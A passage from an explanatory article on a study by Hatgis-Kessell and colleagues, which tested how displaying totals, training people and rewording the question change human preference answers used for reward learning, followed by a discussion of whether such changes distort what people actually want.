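| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Different question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

In seven of these eight cases, the learner also more often found a reward that led to near-optimal behaviour, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this from plots without significance tests. The exception was training people to add up rewards in the same game, which made the learned reward worse. The researchers attribute this to the model people were trained to follow, since several reward functions can explain such answers equally well. Getting people to follow a model is therefore of little use if their answers don't give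 the learner the information it needs to identify the reward.

The first change is only a proof of concept, because displaying a total requires already knowing the reward. Training is practical but tiring. People who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to change, since the control group's answers were already closer to the regret model than to the other model.

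Changing the question is easy, but the effects are hard to predict. In one version of the game, tunnels moved the vehicle to a random place. One question was which path people would prefer to start with. It was meant to make them judge how well each path turned out, luck included, but it significantly moved their answers towards the regret model, which scores the decisions and excludes luck.

One objection is that these changes may alter the preferences people express, giving the learner tidier answers to a question its users didn't have in mind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their reward function into answers, not the reward function itself. They also cite research suggesting that preference labels work like survey answers, which always depend partly on the wording of the question. On that view, "Which path do you prefer?" is not neutral either,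 and an experimenter who doesn't choose a model for people to follow leaves them to choose their own.

This reply is convincing for the delivery game, where all the participants had been taught the same points system and the researchers could check the learned reward against it. It is weaker for someone who is still working out what they want. If a robot's owner has to judge immediate outcomes, they may stop considering where the robot is heading, even if that is what they care about most. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because the participants were following a given reward instead of their own preferences. In a better test, people would teach their own preferences under each version of the question and then choose which of the resulting robots they would rather live with.
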